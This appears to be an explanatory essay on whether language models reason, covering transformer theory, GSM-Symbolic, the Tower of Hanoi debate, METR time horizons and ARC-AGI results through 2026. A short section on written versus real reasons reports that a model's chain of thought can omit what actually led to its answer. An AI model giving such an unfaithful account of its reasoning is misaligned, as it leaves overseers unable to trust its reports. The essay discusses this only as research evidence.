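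Boghossian could still exclude machines because they aren't responsible for their conclusions, but responsibility has little to do with what a system can find out. A machine that fails his test could still work out how to build a better chip. He says he is picking out the kind of inference that matters for judging people's rationality, and he allows that a looser notion may describe what animals and machines do.

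The strict condition also allows for degrees. Boghossian makes an exception for people like the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan, who found many more facts about numbers obvious than the rest of us do. Ramanujan and a schoolchild both take premises to support conclusions, but Ramanujan could make much longer steps. So even if each step either is or isn't an inference, the ability to make them varies enormously.

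### What a transformer can compute

Nearly all language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on the whole text at once, so a longer text adds computation within each layer but doesn't add layers. This limits what a model can do if it has to answer immediately.

For example, suppose five cards lie on a table in the order A B C D E, and someone reads out a list of instructions for rearranging them. One instruction moves the first card to second place, the second to third and the third to first, which gives C A B D E. The next does the same with the third, fourth and fifth places, which gives C A E B D. The same two instructions in the opposite order give E A B C D, so counting how often each instruction occurs isn't enough to work out the final order.

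A person would write down the order of the cards after every instruction. A model that answers immediately can't do this, but it might combine the instructions in pairs, turning eight into four, then two, then one. That takes 3 rounds for 8 instructions, 10 for 1,024 and 20 for about a million. If each round takes one layer, a long enough list will need more layers than the model has. This picture is rough, since a layer can do more than combine pairs. But theorists have shown that, if a widely believed conjecture about computation is true, no transformer can solve the task for lists of every length without intermediate steps.

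*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proves that a transformer can carry out any finite automaton if the number of intermediate steps it may write grows in proportion to the length of the input. A step is one token of text that the model writes and can then read. A finite automaton is a process with a fixed set of states in which each input changes the state. The card task is an example, and its states are the possible orders of the cards. The transformer writes the current state, reads the next instruction and writes the new state.

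Transformers that are allowed a polynomial number of steps can solve exactly the problems in P, the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. A polynomial number of steps is at most some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube.

| Intermediate steps | Example for an input of 1,000 tokens | What transformers can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Cannot do the card task for lists of every length |
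| Logarithmic | about 10 | At most slightly more; Merrill and Sabharwal found no specific problem where it helps |
| Proportional to the input | 1,000 | Any finite automaton, including the card task |
| Polynomial | 1,000,000 (the square) | Exactly the problems in P, such as finding out whether one-way roads connect two towns |

These results are about what some transformer could do with ideal settings. They don't show that training will find those settings, and the proofs assume a slightly modified design. Merrill and Sabharwal also note that a polynomial number of steps would probably be impractical for a large model.

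The levels of ability are distinct. A model that may write a line for each instruction can do something that no amount of training would let it do without writing. This gives the threshold view some support, since a small change in procedure brings a new ability. But there are several levels rather than a single threshold, and a model can move up by writing more, without any change to what it has learned. All of the levels are below Turing-completeness, which would need unlimited steps and memory.

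The rungs are sharply separated only when inputs can grow without limit. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a mathematical version of the card task, with 60 possible rearrangements and lists of 8 to 128 instructions. The models that wrote a chain of thought solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to 1 in 60, the level of guessing, when the researchers erased the chain. Models trained without a chain did well on short lists and failed on long ones, though adding layers let them handle longer lists. So what the theory treats as a difference in kind can look like a gradual decline on lists of ordinary length.

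Tasks also differ in how much they depend on intermediate steps. He and colleagues describe some on which a model without a chain could be right on all but rare inputs. On others, it must fail on a fixed share of inputs once they are long enough. On the card task, it eventually does no better than guessing. When the researchers erased the chains of publicly available reasoning models on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did not reduce accuracy, but shuffling the individual tokens reduced it as much as erasing the whole chain. The models therefore relied on the content of the chain, even if its sentences didn't have to stay in order once written.

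### Reasoning as nothing more than prediction

Some researchers think it is a mistake to apply the word "reasoning" to language models at all. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, takes reasoning to mean thinking logically and systematically, and argues that language models do not do this. A model takes in a text of limited length and gives a probability for each possible next token. Mathematicians call this kind of mapping a Markov kernel. Højer attributes logical-looking output to logical patterns in the training text, and says that nothing in the model guarantees its output will follow them.

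Højer would call what the models do "inference", but in the statistical sense of generalising from a sample, which in machine learning usually means prediction. This is a weaker notion than Boghossian's, and weaker than the definition of reasoning used here, which is drawing a conclusion from information.

Højer suggests two ways to measure how closely a model's predictions follow logic. One is how much its probabilities change when someone rewrites a question without changing its logic. The other is how far the probability of a conclusion that follows from the premises falls short of 1. Suppose we tell a model that Ana is taller than Ben and Ben is taller than Carla, and it gives "Ana" a probability of 0.95 as the tallest. With the sentences in the other order, it gives "Ana" 0.70. The change is 0.25, and the largest shortfall is 0.30. Both numbers would be 0 for a perfectly logical system.

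The mathematical description is correct, but it doesn't show that the models aren't reasoning. Any computer with finite memory moves from one state to the next by a fixed rule, including one running a theorem-proving program. Such a machine plainly applies rules of logic, so the description can't rule out that a language model has learned to apply them too. Højer also describes language models as optimising for the most likely next token, but this leaves out the later training of models such as DeepSeek's R1, whose developers rewarded it for correct answers.

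Højer is right that nothing guarantees consistent logic. But both measures come in degrees, and people wouldn't score 0 on either. A model whose scores fall from 0.3 to 0.001 has become far more dependable at drawing conclusions, whatever we call the process.

### The distance between people

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two early and influential writers on the dangers of AI, argued that on a scale of intelligence running from simple animals to minds far beyond ours, the least and most gifted humans are almost at the same point, because their brains have nearly the same architecture. On this view, an AI that reached the bottom of the human range should pass the top very soon afterwards.

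The LessWrong essay *≤10-year Timelines Remain Unlikely Despite DeepSeek and o3* argues that this argument treats two abilities as one. The first is producing thoughts, such as the idea that occurs to you when you read a question. The second is assessing them, as when you think an idea through and gradually realise it is wrong. Language models went from subhuman to superhuman at producing thoughts within a few years, roughly as the argument predicted. But difficult research requires long chains of steps, each depending on the one before, and one undetected mistake can ruin the whole chain. Measured by the number of such steps, what a clever person can work out in ten minutes is very far from what they can work out in ten years.

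A simple calculation shows how the two pictures can both seem right. Suppose one solver gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and another 99.9 per cent, and neither catches any mistakes. On a single step, they are almost equally good. On a chain of 1,000 steps, the second succeeds about 37 per cent of the time and the first about once in 23,000 attempts. The gap is tiny if one measures single steps and enormous if one measures long chains, as Chilson and Schwitzgebel would expect. Similar brains are therefore poor evidence that people can achieve similar things.

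The same arithmetic means that a slight improvement in reliability could move an AI system far up the scale. The essay guessed that models of the time could manage about four dependent steps. Its author admitted to making up that figure, and later models have far exceeded it. The essay expected progress from there to take more than ten years, but allowed that reasoning in sequence might be a single trick, and that models could then go from 4 steps to 1,000 in two years.

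## Reasoning failures and the claim that language models do not reason

Language models sometimes make mistakes that look absurd in anything that can reason. Some critics conclude that the models don't reason at all. Their argument has two premises:

1. A system that really reasoned would not fail in this way.
2. Language models fail in this way.

Some critics argue that language models don't really reason because they make mistakes a real reasoner would not make. But the failures need checking, since a wrong answer can come from a faulty test or from something other than bad inference. If people who can reason make the same kind of mistakes, then it is false that a real reasoner would not make them. Even a real failure may prove less than critics want, because a student who gets one exam question wrong may have reasoned well about the rest.

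### Old problems with new names and numbers

GSM8K is a public collection of more than 8,000 school mathematics problems. Developers often use it to test language models, whose training data may include the questions and answers. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and made 50 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. The solution steps stayed the same, so a drop in accuracy would suggest that a model had relied on memory.

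"GSM-Symbolic" tested 25 models on grade-school math problems and on new versions of those problems with different names and numbers. Of these models, 21 scored higher on the original problems than they typically did on the new versions. Changing the numbers lowered scores more than changing the names. The score of GPT-4o, then one of the strongest models, dropped by a negligible amount.

The researchers also made the problems longer. In one problem, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so a 60-minute call costs $31. In a harder version, the rate falls again, to $0.30, after 25 minutes, and the call costs $24. The hardest version adds a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which lowers the total to $18. Accuracy fell with each added clause, and by more each time.

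Accuracy fell most when problems included irrelevant details. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185. On such problems, the accuracy of the small model Phi-3-mini fell by more than 65 per cent, and even o1-preview did much worse than without the irrelevant details. Most models did no better after seeing eight solved versions of the same problem without the irrelevant detail. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce steps from their training data.

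Part of this evidence is weaker than it first seemed. A model that can solve 80 per cent of such problems will often score 76 or 84 on a set of 100 by chance. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated the test of new names and numbers on 20 of the models and found a statistically significant change in only 8. The new numbers also tended to be larger than the old ones, which explained half of the remaining cases. They did not test OpenAI's models or repeat the experiment with irrelevant details, so the kiwi result stands.

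Even a real drop shows only that memory contributed to the original score. A model that falls from 80 to 74 per cent still solves 74 per cent of problems whose answers it can't have memorised, so it must have learned methods that work with new numbers, whether these are shortcuts or proper inferences.

Several of the eight models with a significant change, including Llama-3-8B and gemma-2-9b, are base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training in answering questions. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, argue that a base model's wrong answer may not be an attempt at a right one. Textbooks sometimes print a wrong answer and then explain the mistake, and a base model that continues a question in this style is doing what its developers trained it to do. Its right answers may also be accidents of phrasing. A base model's answers, right or wrong, therefore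 reveal little about models with further training.

Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, tested four somewhat newer models on 4,473 altered versions of the same 100 problems. The stronger models coped well with paraphrases, typing errors and unusual formatting, and Gemini 2.5 Flash also coped with irrelevant sentences. But all four did badly when a contradictory instruction followed the problem or when the problem had an impossible premise. Given an impossible premise, they calculated an answer instead of pointing out the impossibility, although they reliably noticed when a problem left out essential information. So some later models have largely overcome the weakness shown by the kiwi problem, but other weaknesses remain.

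### Puzzles that grow harder

In the Tower of Hanoi, a player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Before the largest disk can move, all the others must go to the spare peg, and afterwards they must all move again onto the largest disk. Each extra disk therefore doubles the minimum number of moves and adds one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

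*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a study by Apple researchers, compared reasoning models with ordinary ones on the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. It tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, for example, and ran 25 attempts at each level of difficulty. On easy puzzles, the ordinary models did as well or better and wrote less. On puzzles of medium difficulty, the reasoning models did better. On hard ones, both kinds scored close to zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models began to collapse at seven or eight disks.

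The researchers also found that as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which performance collapsed, the models started to write shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of room for longer ones. Even when the researchers supplied the full procedure for solving the puzzle, so that the models only had to carry it out, performance collapsed at about the same point.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, welcomed the results in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He wrote that even the newest reasoning models "fail to reason beyond the distribution reliably", meaning that they do not reason reliably about problems unlike those in their training data.

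Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a comment that the model Claude Opus largely wrote, and pointed out that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, pairs of people must cross a river in a small boat, and nobody may be near another person's bodyguard without their own. The puzzle is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the researchers had counted every such case as a failure. Lawsen also argued that long lists of moves run into output limits, and that models sometimes wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short. When asked for a program that would print the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, several models wrote a correct one, though Lawsen ran too few trials for firm statistics.

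The objection about impossible puzzles is right, and Shojaee and colleagues dropped those puzzles from a revised version. The objection about length is weaker. By Lawsen's own estimate, the models could fit the moves for about 12 disks in their output, well beyond the point where their accuracy collapsed. On eight disks, the first illegal move typically came around move 40 of 255, and keeping the answer short doesn't explain an illegal move. The program is also weak evidence of reasoning, because the solution to this puzzle is a standard programming exercise that the models had probably seen many times.

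Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested whether length explained the failures by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time. It still began to fail the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks. The results on River Crossing changed greatly once they used only solvable puzzles. The model succeeded with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings, but often failed with four or five pairs and a boat for three. With room for four, one pair can stay in the boat and fetch the others one pair at a time, so the solution is long but simple. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of how much reasoning a puzzle needs.

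### Small errors on long tasks

A sudden collapse can occur without any sudden loss of ability. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that a model's internal calculations are always slightly off, and that on long repetitive tasks these small errors build up until one pushes the model to a wrong token. Their formula for accuracy depends on two numbers, a rate of noise *r* and the number of wrong tokens that compete with the right one. If that second number is two, the accuracy *a* on a task of length *c* is

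$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)}.$$

When *r* is 0.0001, for example, accuracy is 98 per cent at length 50, 63 per cent at 100, 22 per cent at 200 and 1 per cent at 1,000. A researcher who tested only lengths 50 and 1,000 might conclude that the model's reasoning breaks down somewhere between them, although its noise rate is the same at every length.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on eight tasks and three reasoning models, using about 200,000 prompts. It fitted most of the results well but deviated in some cases and failed completely in one. If errors of this kind caused the Apple results, it makes sense that supplying the procedure didn't help, because the models weren't failing for lack of one. This would also fit the finding that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed even when Shojaee and colleagues removed the randomness from its choice of words, since these errors arise before the model chooses a word.

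Small errors building up over a long task can't explain every failure. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but failed at River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. In River Crossing, it typically broke a rule after about four moves, too early for small errors to have built up. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that the model had seen fewer examples of River Crossing because the puzzle is rarer on the web. If so, the model's ability to reason depended on how familiar the material was, as critics had said.

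In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck said that the Apple results came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and that models from GPT-5.5 onward don't have the problem. He gave no new measurements and said it would be interesting to revisit the experiments. The results show what models could do in early 2025 but don't establish a fixed limit.

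### Written reasons and real reasons

Another doubt concerns cases where the model is right. Anthropic's experiment with hints showed that a chain of thought can leave out what led to the answer. Several experiments that Quanta Magazine describes suggest that much of what it does contain may not matter either:

- Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that a meaningless string of dots could work in place of a readable chain of thought.
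- At Arizona State University, Subbarao Kambhampati's group replaced the correct chains used in training with incorrect or irrelevant ones, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. A model trained only on correct chains still wrote some invalid ones, even when its solution was right.
- A study of leading open models found that between 30 and 60 per cent of the steps in their chains had very little effect on the answers to mathematics questions.

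Kambhampati compares the chain of thought to the mumbling someone does to jog their memory. In his view, the extra text makes the model more likely to retrieve something useful from its training, and the text's meaning hardly matters. He calls the process "approximate retrieval" and places it between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

A model may have reasoned even if the reasons it wrote down aren't the real ones. Suppose someone adds 36 and 59 by adding 60 and taking away 1, but writes down the method of carrying digits that they learned at school. Their written account is false, but they did work out the answer. Conversely, a student can copy out a correct proof without understanding it or doing any of the reasoning. So checking whether a chain of thought is valid isn't enough to prove whether the model reasoned.

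The dots don't show that written steps are useless either. Dots give a model room for more computation, which may be all it needs on some tasks, but they can't record the order of the cards after each instruction in the card task described earlier. He and colleagues found that erasing the chain reduced models to guessing on that task and made public reasoning models much worse at mathematics. The content of a chain evidently matters more on some tasks than on others, and even within one chain, many steps can be padding while others are essential.

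Unreliable explanations are still a serious drawback. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute told Quanta Magazine that people want a system to get the right answer for the right reason so that they can trust it, including when nobody can easily check the result. Unreliable explanations are a good reason to be cautious about using a system, but they don't settle whether it reasons.

### Mistakes that people make too

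*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) surveys hundreds of studies and sorts the failures in two ways. The first is by type of reasoning: intuitive judgement, formal logic, or reasoning about the physical world. The second is by type of failure: those that stem from the design of language models, those confined to particular uses, and those where a trivial change to the question changes the answer. The survey does not try to settle whether language models really reason.

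Some of the reported reasoning failures are unusual in people. When a text gives a value and later updates it, for instance, the old value interferes with recalling the new one far more in language models than in people. Other failures are common in people too. Language models give too much weight to the first number they see, favour information that fits their existing assumptions, and answer differently when someone rephrases a question without changing its logic. Psychologists found all these biases in people long before language models existed, so if the biases proved that a system can't reason, they would also prove that people can't.

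A comparison of people and models on sentences with "if" shows how much judgments about reasoning depend on what counts as a failure. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) gave the same short texts to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. In one text, the lawn has not been mowed, and Mary had said, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get 50€." The question is whether Paul got the money. In another, John isn't hungry, and Mary says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven." The question is whether there is pizza.

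Mary's statements don't logically determine the answer to either question, because they cover only the cases where Paul mows or John is hungry. But people took the promise to mean that Paul gets paid only if he mows, and answered "no" more than 88 per cent of the time. They took the pizza to be there whether or not John is hungry, and answered "yes" about 57 per cent of the time.

Morosi and colleagues counted these human readings as correct. Many of the leading models of late 2025, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, kept to strict logic and so scored badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer on 11 per cent of questions like the lawn one and 3 per cent of those like the pizza one. Other models, including Llama 3.3, read every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 therefore scored 97 per cent on the lawn type but only 17 per cent on the pizza type. Models trained for reasoning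 did no better on average than the others.

This is good evidence that language models don't yet interpret conversation as people do, but poor evidence that they don't reason, since many of them failed by sticking to the logic. In the kiwi problem, models made nearly the opposite mistake. People usually mention a detail because it matters, and a model that assumed this about the five small kiwis would subtract them. Using language well requires knowing when to go beyond the literal words, and a system can be bad at this while being good at deduction.

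### A proof that nobody had written

In May 2026, a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous open problem in mathematics. The problem asks how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. With three points the answer is three pairs, in a triangle with equal sides. With four it is five pairs, in two such triangles that share a side. The hard part is working out how fast the number can grow as *n* gets large.

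Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI's model found the unit distance proof in one shot. Many AI systems for mathematics work with software that checks each step. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus, for example, relies on the proof checker Lean. When such a system succeeds, the checker is part of the reason. Bubeck said that OpenAI's model did not use one for this proof.

Nobody had solved the problem before, so the model can't have remembered the solution, and luck is an unlikely explanation for a long proof. Kambhampati accepts the result but thinks that reasoning models generally combine steps of the kind they saw in training. That may be so, and human mathematicians also build new proofs largely from techniques they have learned. But if a model combines the steps so that each follows from what came before and the last one settles an open question, it has drawn a conclusion from information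 by inference, which is what reasoning means here.

Marcus (2026) called GPT-6 Astra impressive and probably a genuine advance in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, published the day OpenAI released the model. He had argued for nearly a decade that AI needs symbolic world models, which are explicit representations of objects and the rules they follow. While solving unfamiliar puzzles from the ARC-AGI-3 test, Astra wrote itself compact symbolic notes on the state of the puzzle and what each control did. Marcus found this "extraordinarily vindicating".

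He called his assessment very tentative. For him, the key question is how robust the ability is. He expected the model to do best on tasks with checkable answers, as in mathematics and programming, and to run into many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. He also regretted that outsiders know so little about how it works. These doubts are reasonable, but they concern how widely and dependably the model reasons. Even in 2025, he complained that models didn't reason "reliably" on unfamiliar problems, which is compatible with their reasoning some of the time.

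### Uneven reasoning

If language models did not reason at all, changing the numbers in school problems would have reduced their scores to the level of guessing, and no model would have proved an open conjecture or settled a problem like unit distance. But models do not reason equally well about everything, and the same model often succeeds at one task and fails at another that seems no harder. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could manage 31 moves in one puzzle but not 11 in another, and the models in Golsefid's study noticed missing information but not impossible premises.

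The evidence best fits uneven reasoning. Language models draw some kinds of inference well and others badly, and their success depends on the familiarity of the material and the length and wording of the task. This is close to what Chilson and Schwitzgebel mean by "strange intelligence". Some of the contrast between successes and failures reflects progress, since most of the failures come from models of 2024 and 2025, while the unit distance proof comes from a model of 2026. We therefore can't infer from the older failures how uneven the newest models are.

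Someone who holds the threshold view can reply that a system without general reasoning would also look uneven if it had learned many separate methods. These experiments don't rule that out. But if the reply is right, a system without general reasoning can solve a famous open problem in mathematics, so the lack of general reasoning would not guarantee that AI systems can't do original research, including research on AI.

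## Measured levels of reasoning and sudden jumps in scores

A single test score can hide very uneven reasoning. A model that gets 80 per cent of a test right may fail only on the hardest questions, or it may fail on every question that involves, say, keeping track of dates. Researchers have built scales that measure how demanding a task can get before a model usually fails. Scores on some tests have jumped from almost nothing to nearly full marks within months, which is what one might expect if AI systems had crossed a threshold.

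### Rating questions by what they demand

In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025, published in Nature in 2026), Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rated questions first and then models. They wrote 18 guides, each for rating one kind of demand a question makes, from 0 for none to 5 or more. Eleven guides cover abilities such as logical reasoning, reasoning about quantities and understanding other minds. Five cover fields of knowledge, and the other two cover how unusual a question is and how long it takes.

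A puzzle with premises such as "all A are B" and "no C are D" might rate 4 for logical reasoning and 0 for understanding minds. In another question, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne then moves it to a box. Working out that Sally will look in the basket might rate 4 for understanding minds and 0 for quantities.

The team applied the guides to 16,108 questions from 20 existing tests. This took almost 290,000 ratings, so they had GPT-4o do the rating. On a sample of questions, its ratings agreed closely with the consensus of five people.

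To measure a model's ability on one of the scales, they take the questions on which no other demand is higher and work out how often the model succeeds at each level. They then fit an S-shaped curve to the results. A simple curve of this kind is

$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-k(A-D)}},$$

where *P* is the chance of success, *D* is the demand of the question, *A* is the model's ability and *k* sets how steeply success falls as questions get harder. When *D* equals *A*, the chance is exactly one half, and this is how Zhou and colleagues define ability. Meta's Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of natural science. If *k* were 1, it would answer 91 per cent of questions correctly at level 2, 79 per cent at level 3 and 33 per cent at level 5.

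An ordinary score depends on the mix of easy and hard questions, but this number doesn't. Llama got 62 per cent of the natural-science questions right. Adding hundreds of copies of the hardest ones would push its score below 40 per cent without changing its ability or its success rate at each level of difficulty.

The separate scales can also explain failures that an average would not show. Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question requires 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail because the question requires 4 on the second scale and the model has only 2, even though the model's average is 2.25 and the question's is 1.25. Predictions from these ratings worked better on unfamiliar tests than the other methods Zhou and colleagues tried.

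The study tested 15 language models. How much a model knew depended mostly on its size. Models that wrote long chains of thought were better at logic and quantities and, more surprisingly, at understanding minds. Reasoning and knowledge can therefore improve separately, which is evidence for using several scales. This doesn't refute the threshold view, because the method gives a graded score to any model, even one with no general reasoning.

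### Time horizons

METR measures a task's difficulty in a more familiar unit, the time it takes a skilled person. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* explains the calculation. Researchers record how long experts take to do various tasks, then estimate how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance reaches 50 per cent.

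In March 2025, the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, METR, 20 November 2026) puts the best public models at up to 27 hours, on a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers. It estimates that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold in a year.

A model with a 27-hour horizon can't be relied on to do a day's work. Suppose it is equally likely to go wrong in every hour of a task and has a 50 per cent chance of finishing a 27-hour task. It then has an 80 per cent chance of finishing a task of about 9 hours, but a 99 per cent chance only if the task takes 23 minutes or less. Real failures may not follow this pattern. METR also publishes horizons for 80 per cent success.

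Longer tasks don't always need better reasoning. Ten easy sums marked as a single question are harder to get right than one sum, because there are more chances to slip, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues call this "amalgamation" and rate the length of a question separately from the reasoning it demands. A time horizon combines the two. It could double because a model reasons better, makes fewer slips, or keeps better track of what it has already done. The cause may not matter to an employer, but a longer time horizon doesn't by itself show that reasoning has improved.

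The exact figures are also uncertain. According to METR, most of the tasks in its original set took people eight hours or less, which left few hard enough for the strongest models. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had only guessed how long a person would take on many of the longest tasks. Cotra, who works at METR, forecast at the start of 2026 that the best time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought this much too conservative. The November figure was close to the original forecast, although METR had changed the tasks by then.

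We know more about how fast time horizons are growing than about how long they are. In ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), a reanalysis posted on LessWrong, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent under every variation, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a horizon of 27 hours could really be anywhere from 12 to 62. If METR had overestimated how long people take on every task by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would be unaffected.

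These growth rates come mainly from tasks with answers that a computer can check. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff didn't consider any of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The research institute Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which mostly cover programming and mathematics. It warned that the same might not hold where answers are harder to check, because developers can't apply reinforcement learning as easily there.

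### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the ARC-AGI tests to measure how well a system handles problems unlike any it has seen before. Each task in the first two versions shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid in each pair into the second. For example, the rule might be to fill every closed shape with yellow. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid.

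Chollet meant ARC-AGI-1 to be a minimal test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems without relying on knowledge or practised skills. In January 2025, shortly after OpenAI announced that its o3 model had done well on the test, he wrote that a system that fails it has almost no ability to adapt. He wrote that a system that passes has "non-zero fluid intelligence", but that little can be concluded from passing about how much it has or how close it is to a human.

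This remark is consistent with both a threshold and degrees. There is a difference between having no fluid intelligence and having some, but Chollet thinks a system above that threshold can have more or less of it and that the amount matters, contrary to the threshold view.

Small programs have since shown that the threshold for solving some of these puzzles is low. A network with about 7 million parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, solved about 45 per cent of ARC-AGI-1, and the paper describing it won an award in 2025, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests. Large language models have many thousands of times as many parameters. Another program, which had no training before it saw the puzzles, solved between 20 and 34 per cent. Neither program can hold a conversation or do research, so a system can evidently have a little of the ability the test measures and still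 be useless for almost everything else.

ARC-AGI-2 has more complex puzzles, so it separates systems that would score similarly on the first test. The same two programs scored about 8 and 4 per cent on it. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that 1,455 teams entered that year's competition, which strictly limits computing power, and that the best scored 24 per cent. Commercial models, which are not bound by those limits, did better. ARC Prize (2025) reported that in December 2025 the best scored 37.6 per cent, and that a model scored 54 per cent when software made it revise its answers repeatedly.

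A year later, four teams in the competition had passed 85 per cent, and the winner, Yi-Chia Chen, had reached 91.25, according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entrant's system, which scored 87 per cent on the public leaderboard. Several copies of an open language model wrote programs that might solve a puzzle and tested them on the examples. A further step then inspected and revised the results. Frieder also had to compress the model to fit the permitted hardware, and attributes the score to many complementary choices rather than any single component.

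This is one developer's experience, but it doesn't look like the discovery of a missing ingredient. A defender of the threshold view could answer that the language model could already reason generally before Frieder started. If so, that ability was of limited use for these puzzles until people had built a good deal of software around the model.

### ARC-AGI-3 from March to December 2026

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, consists of games without instructions. Zeng, Wang and colleagues write in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that a player gets a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares and a list of allowed actions. The player has to find out by trial and error what the actions do and what counts as winning. The score compares the number of actions a system takes on each level with the number people need when they first see that level. A system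 gets 100 per cent if it completes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline.

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) found that people can solve all of the games in its test. The best AI system at launch scored 0.51 per cent. The Decoder reported that the test's creators took such scores as a sign of how far AI was from adapting as people do. But OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8 per cent in July, GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 per cent at the beginning of September, and Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 81.2 per cent by December.

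These scores come from ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. With this harness, a model carries forward only the notes it selects. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning state between requests and condenses long conversations so that they still fit. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with the second harness.

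Both sets of results, which ARC Prize published in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, also show what happens when a single model spends more or less effort on reasoning:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
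| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, going from medium to high effort added 16 points, and the next two steps added only about 5 and 3. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* reports that gains from longer thinking typically level off like this. Unusually, more effort also cost less here, because Astra then needed fewer actions to find solutions, and so fewer requests overall.

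Astra has learned the same things at every setting, so if it has general reasoning when it scores 62.7 per cent, it also has it when it scores 38.6 per cent. Deutsch could easily accept this, since he has always allowed that speed and memory affect what a mind gets done. But then we can't infer from a low score that a system lacks general reasoning, or from a rising score that it has just acquired it.

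### Memory and method

With the Provider Adapter, reasoning effort made hardly any difference to Astra's score. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra scored 96.7 per cent even with effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort with the standard harness. Similarly, someone who remembers the whole of an unfamiliar game may play better without thinking very hard than someone who forgets everything between moves except a few notes, because they don't have to keep working out the same things.

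Constantin also objects to comparing Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8 per cent, as many people did after the launch, because the two models used different harnesses. A fair comparison is Astra's 62.7 per cent with Sol's 7.8, which is still an eightfold rise in about two months.

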